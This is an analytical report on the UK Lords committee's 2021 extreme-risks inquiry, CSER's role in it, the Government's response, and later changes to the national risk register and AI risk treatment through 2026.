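Sam Hilton, a CSER research affiliate, had argued for several of these changes to the NSRA, though the centre's own submission did not propose them. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton called for an independent government Chief Risk Officer with a supporting unit and described the two-year window as inadequate. Hilton cited disinformation as an example of a growing risk, which officials added to the public register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G phone equipment. Much of Hilton's evidence came from a 2020 paper written with Caroline Baylon, drawing on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants.

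Other witnesses supported the same reforms, as the comparison below shows. They included Lord Harris of Haringey, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission; Kristen MacAskill, who lectured in engineering at Cambridge; and Charlotte Pickles, who directed the think tank Reform.

| Recommendation | Witnesses the committee cited | Hilton | CSER's submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent office under a Chief Risk Officer | Letwin and Spiegelhalter, for an independent body | Proposed the officer and a unit | Not proposed |
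| Longer time window | Vallance, Harris | Called two years inadequate | Not proposed |
| Vulnerability matrix | MacAskill and Hall, for related methods | Wanted more use of vulnerability assessments | Stressed vulnerability but proposed no matrix |
| Several scenarios per risk | Vallance, Beddington, Walport | Suggested worst cases before and after mitigation | Not proposed |
| Cascading scenarios | Hall, on linked infrastructure | Wanted more attention to linked risks | Stressed combined harms but proposed no change to the NSRA |
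| Publication by default | Pickles, for greater openness | Wanted more of the NSRA made public | Asked for transparent foresight only |

Hilton's evidence comes closest to the committee's package as a whole, and includes the title of Chief Risk Officer. But the committee did not cite it in the body of the report, and could have drawn most of the package from witnesses it did cite.

The committee also left out some of Hilton's most important criticisms. Hilton estimated that COVID-19 would score 7 or 8 if the impact scale continued in the same pattern beyond its top score of 5. The committee called the impact assessments unsuitable for high-impact, low-likelihood risks but did not recommend extending the scale.

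The committee also did not recommend changing the entry threshold, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Hilton argued that the threshold forced officials to exclude some risks based on "extremely speculative" estimates, and that some of these risks could kill millions of people in the UK but would be fairly cheap to prepare for. A catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, with a yearly chance just below the threshold, would not appear in the assessment, even though its expected toll is nearly 100 deaths a year. The 15-year assessments would presumably not help, because they would accompany risks that had already qualified. For the risks that concern CSER, a longer scale and a lower threshold might have mattered more than most of the changes the committee proposed.

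CSER said in response that several of the report's recommendations, including the Chief Risk Officer and the longer window, had featured in recent work by CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute and other UK researchers. Hilton's evidence supports this claim, but the overlap does not prove that the committee took the ideas from these researchers. CSER also listed ten people who had contributed evidence, and Hilton was not among them. The committee had proposed a single office, concerned with the UK's own preparedness, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, praised the proposal for "specific offices tasked with leading on global risk mitigation".

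### Members' links to CSER

Three of the committee's twelve members declared links to CSER. Lord Browne and Lord Triesman were visiting researchers there, and Lord Rees, a co-founder, declared his involvement in relevant research. These links show that the three members knew CSER's work, but they don't show who proposed or drafted any recommendation.

Other members had comparable ties. Lord Clement-Jones sat on the advisory board of Airmic, an association of risk managers whose evidence the committee cited. Lord Arbuthnot, the chair, advised a council concerned with protecting electricity supplies from geomagnetic storms, and the report included a separate box on space weather. If the CSER links were proof of influence, these ties would be too. If the three members had steered the report towards CSER's agenda, it would probably have said more about AI and extinction, and might have used the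 classification Rees had helped write.

There is better evidence of influence before the inquiry began. Hilton disclosed that the 2020 paper was written alongside work for Rees on "advocating for this committee to be set up". People connected with CSER therefore campaigned for the inquiry as well as giving evidence to it. The campaign's effect is hard to judge, because the pandemic had already given the Lords a strong reason to examine the country's planning.

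## How the Government replied and what has changed since

The Government replied to the committee on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). It accepted nine of the 30 recommendations outright and agreed with the "principle" of another 18. It rejected two: a legal duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited business continuity plans, and pay for volunteers who miss work to help in an emergency. It postponed a decision on the remaining one, a new name for the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

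Members of the committee later said that the Government had accepted all but two of their recommendations. That count is generous, because the 18 it accepted in principle included the committee's two largest proposals, the new office and the redesigned NSRA, and the Government carried out only part of each.

| Proposal | Government's answer, March 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent office and Chief Risk Officer | Agreed on better oversight, postponed the office and the post | No office or Chief Risk Officer; a Cabinet Office directorate and a programme of outside panels |
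| Five-year window, with some 15-year assessments | Partly accepted: up to five years for some risks | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for attacks; a separate analysis of chronic risks |
| Vulnerability matrix | Promised only to consider a greater focus on vulnerability | Public register still uses impact and likelihood |
| Several scenarios per risk, and cascading scenarios | Accepted several scenarios for some risks; offered exercises on cascading ones | One main scenario per risk, with a few linked ones; method under review |
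| Publication by default | Agreed in principle, without promising to publish the less secret NSRA | Fuller public register that omits some sensitive risks |
| International action | Accepted | New work on disease surveillance |

### The Government's case

The Cabinet Office agreed that departments' plans needed stronger checks but wanted to introduce them within existing structures. It promised to reconsider the office and the Chief Risk Officer after the COVID-19 inquiry and a Home Office-led review of crisis capabilities. It was mainly concerned that a new body might weaken the accountability of the departments that manage each risk.

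Angela Eagle, the Security Minister, made this argument more fully to a new Lords committee in July 2026. In the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), she said that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies, because a separate organisation would have to prepare for everything "without having any of the specialist knowledge". Roger Hargreaves of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, who had also appeared before the earlier committee, added that with such an organisation, people would treat resilience as a separate task instead of part of all their work.

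This is a good argument against an agency that would run the response to every emergency. It is weaker against the office proposed in 2021, which would mainly have set standards and audited plans, because auditing a plan does not make the auditor responsible for it.

The Cabinet Office also answered the criticism that the NSRA was only a list of separate risks. It pointed out that officials already used the NSRA to produce the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which combine the effects of all the listed risks into benchmarks for general capabilities. It argued that this gave the country some protection even against unforeseen risks. But a catastrophe that officials leave off the list as too unlikely cannot raise the benchmarks, however much damage it would do.

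On the time window, the Cabinet Office said uncertainty about malicious risks became "unacceptably high beyond 2 years". It agreed to look up to five years ahead for other risks where appropriate, update the assessment continuously, and assess chronic risks by a separate method. It did not take up the proposal for 15-year assessments of low-likelihood risks and the most significant risks.

### The Lords debate of January 2023

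The House of Lords debated the committee's report on 12 January 2023, less than four weeks after the Government published a new strategy, the Resilience Framework. The UK Government's *Government to strengthen national resilience* (2022) described the Framework as making resilience a "national endeavour" for the first time. In the Framework, the Government promised an annual statement to Parliament, a training academy and a national programme of exercises.

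Lord Arbuthnot, the committee's chair, called the Framework "a good start" but "shy" about independent challenge, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. He was also uneasy about the Treasury's promise in the document to keep seeking the best value for money, because he thought its existing approach discouraged spending on disasters that might never happen.

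Lord Rees said the country was "still in denial" about new threats, including engineered viruses, massive cyberattacks, cascading infrastructure failures and accidental nuclear war. Because some of these threats were growing every year, he wanted the Government to plan perhaps 20 years ahead. He also called for a full-time Cabinet minister for resilience and an independent institute, established by law, that could tell Parliament whether ministers' claims were realistic.

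Lord Clement-Jones said he had joined the committee hoping to examine existential risks, particularly those from AI. Instead, the members found a Government that rarely looked more than two years ahead. He said it had failed to plan adequately for artificial general intelligence or climate change, or even for medium-term risks. He asked why the Framework contained no commitment to look beyond five years. His account suggests that the committee wrote so little about AI partly because it found more basic faults in the system and concentrated on those.

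Another member disputed the Government's claim that it had already identified many of the improvements itself. He said that neither the ministers nor the officials who gave evidence had seemed to treat the problems with enough urgency.

The minister who replied for the Government confirmed that it had decided against a new body. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the minister said the Government was instead taking steps to address "the spirit of the committee's recommendations". These included a head of resilience, a resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office and a separate crisis management unit. The minister also presented the UK Resilience Forum, a group of public, private and voluntary organisations, as a source of independent challenge. This was much less than the committee wanted, since a forum can question ministers but cannot audit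 their departments.

### Who checks the departments now

In 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached similar conclusions to the Lords committee in its first report. It recommended an independent statutory body for preparedness and said that the Cabinet Office, rather than a single department, should lead on emergencies affecting the whole of society. The Government kept the lead-department system but gave the Cabinet Office joint responsibility for the largest emergencies. Hargreaves described the change in 2026 as an adjustment to a model that "worked really well".

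In 2025, the Cabinet Office merged its resilience directorate and crisis unit into a single COBR Directorate, named after the rooms where ministers and officials meet in emergencies. It has also developed a programme of independent panels to examine preparations for the worst crises. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), technical experts from outside government will assess the plans and recommend improvements. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025.

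The panels come closer to the committee's proposal than anything the Government offered in 2022. But the Cabinet Office convenes them, and it also helps lead the preparations they examine. The committee had wanted an office outside departments, with audits sent to Parliament every year.

Parliament now receives an annual statement on resilience, which the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister delivered in July 2026 (Defence Online, 2026). In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called for the Prime Minister to give it in future (*Are we ready?*, 2026). The committee also wanted a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest civil service grade. The 2021 committee had rejected the idea that a minister would solve the problem. Eagle also opposed having a dedicated minister and argued that a minister with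 wider security duties was better placed to deal with connected risks.

### How officials score risks now

The time window has changed as the Cabinet Office proposed in 2022. According to the UK government's guide to the 2026 National Risk Register, officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of malicious risks over two. They plot both kinds on the same grid, using the following scale.

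| Likelihood score | Chance within the window |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

This makes some comparisons misleading. Suppose an attack and an accident each have a steady 2% chance of happening every year. The chance of the attack over two years is 4.0%, which scores 3, while the chance of the accident over five years is 9.6%, which scores 4. The accident gets a higher score even though the two are equally likely in any given year. The Government merged its two earlier assessments in 2019 partly to make malicious and accidental risks directly comparable, and the different timescales work against that aim.

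In 2025 the Government published the *Chronic risks analysis*, its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. It covers 26 risks, including climate change and biodiversity loss. This partly meets the committee's request for a longer view. But a sudden catastrophe with a low annual likelihood is not a chronic risk, and the Government has not adopted the 15-year assessment the committee wanted for such events.

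The impact scale still ends at 5, now labelled "catastrophic". In the 2026 register, a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill has the same impact score as a national power cut or a major failure of the water supply. The Government has therefore not fixed the problem that Sam Hilton, the CSER affiliate, raised in 2021 about the top of the scale.

Officials used to base the pandemic scenario on influenza, but they now plan for an unknown pathogen, "disease X", and consider all five routes of transmission. They put the chance of such a pandemic at 5% to 25% over five years, or about 1% to 5.6% a year if the risk is steady.

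Progress on multiple scenarios has been slower. In March 2022, the Cabinet Office said it had agreed to include several scenarios for a risk where this would reduce uncertainty and where the effects would differ. The 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office still describes its method as using a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. It is now reviewing the method again, partly to consider multiple scenarios, and plans to introduce changes from 2027.

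The Cabinet Office has done more to test how emergencies spread from one sector to another. Exercise Pegasus in 2025 was the country's largest ever pandemic exercise and involved central, devolved and local government. But the new Lords committee concluded that most plans still dealt with one emergency at a time, not with several that happen together or cause one another.

The Government has not added vulnerability to the public grid, but it has begun to measure parts of it separately. A new Risk Vulnerability Tool estimates how many people would suffer disproportionately from selected risks. Officials also assess 23 national response capabilities against the worst-case scenarios, and in 2026 they set up a team to challenge the results. Assessing capabilities could be more useful than a single vulnerability score because it shows which ones need work. However, the assessment is internal,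 so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the country is prepared.

### Publication and international action

The public register is now much more detailed. The 2020 edition had 38 broad categories. The 2026 edition lists 95 risks and scenarios and places most of them on the grid. The Government calls its approach "transparent by default", though it leaves out some highly sensitive risks.

The change began with the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023*. A minister wrote in its foreword that the country needed to be "more open than ever" about risk. This goes a long way towards what the 2021 committee wanted, though the Government still does not publish the less secret version of the NSRA itself. The new committee complained in 2026 that ministers were still not open enough with the public, particularly about hostile acts by Russia, China and Iran.

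The Government accepted only one of the six proposals, international action, without qualification. The committee had asked which international agreements the Government wanted, but the Cabinet Office left this central question to its forthcoming strategy and listed work already under way, including support for a World Health Organization network to track pathogens. The Government published a new Biological Security Strategy in 2023 and, in 2026, a plan for monitoring biological threats.

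The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank separate from CSER, wanted the UK to go further and press for a permanent international forum on extreme risks. Lord Browne, who had ties to CSER, raised this proposal in the 2023 debate, but CSER's 2021 submission to the Lords did not include it.

### Who received credit

The Government gave the committee some credit for the changes. In its 2022 response, the Cabinet Office said it would consider vulnerability more closely because of recommendations by the committee and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the NSRA at the Government's request. Browne told the Lords that Oliver Dowden, the Cabinet Office minister responsible for resilience, had acknowledged in a letter to peers that the Resilience Framework built on the committee's work.

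The case for crediting other inquiries with these changes is at least as strong. The Emergency Planning College, which trains officials and emergency planners, linked the updated risk assessment method to the Academy's review. In 2026, the Cabinet Office attributed improvements in its crisis response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. These inquiries examined many of the same faults within a few years of one another, so it is difficult to tell which of them caused a particular change.

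The Cabinet Office did not mention CSER in its 2022 response. CSER had sent evidence in September 2021 to the consultation that preceded the Framework. The Cabinet Office said it would use what it had learned from that consultation, but it did not connect any of its decisions to CSER's evidence. Any influence CSER had on the Government's reforms may have come through the committee, and the Government's documents do not show how large that influence was.

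### AI in the national risk documents

The Government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* has an entry on the use and capability of AI, alongside others on cyber security and dependence on digital platforms. When departments update their assessment of an acute risk, they must show how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse. In the guide to the 2026 register, for example, the Government explains that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

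This is an advance on the Lords report of 2021, which made no recommendations on AI. It also suits gradual harms, such as job losses or the spread of convincing fake videos, both of which concerned the Cabinet Office in 2026. It is less suitable for a sudden loss of control over an advanced AI system, which would fit the Government's definition of an acute risk as a distinct event that requires an emergency response.

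In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next national register would include a loss of control over AI. Jarvis (2026), answering for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not commit it either way, but said that the Government already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a separate AI risk register. The Government added seven risks to the national register that July, including election interference and a failure of digital systems, but not a loss of control over AI.

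One practical reason to leave out an AI scenario is that officials would have to write a plausible one and estimate its likelihood over a few years, with no past event to guide them. They face much the same difficulty with "disease X", which they included because planners need something to prepare for. An AI scenario could serve the same purpose even if its likelihood score were unreliable.

The AI Security Institute, which the Government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, provides some of the outside scrutiny of AI developers that CSER proposed. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Government said at the launch that the institute would not be a regulator, and companies gave it access to their models voluntarily. CSER had wanted regulation and auditing that would hold developers to account, which requires consequences for companies that refuse or fail a test.

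Britain has supported voluntary commitments on military AI more readily than the bans CSER wanted it to pursue. In 2022, it joined France and the United States in promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which addressed part of CSER's chief concern. In 2023, it endorsed a non-binding international call for responsible military use of AI. But in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, British diplomats opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.
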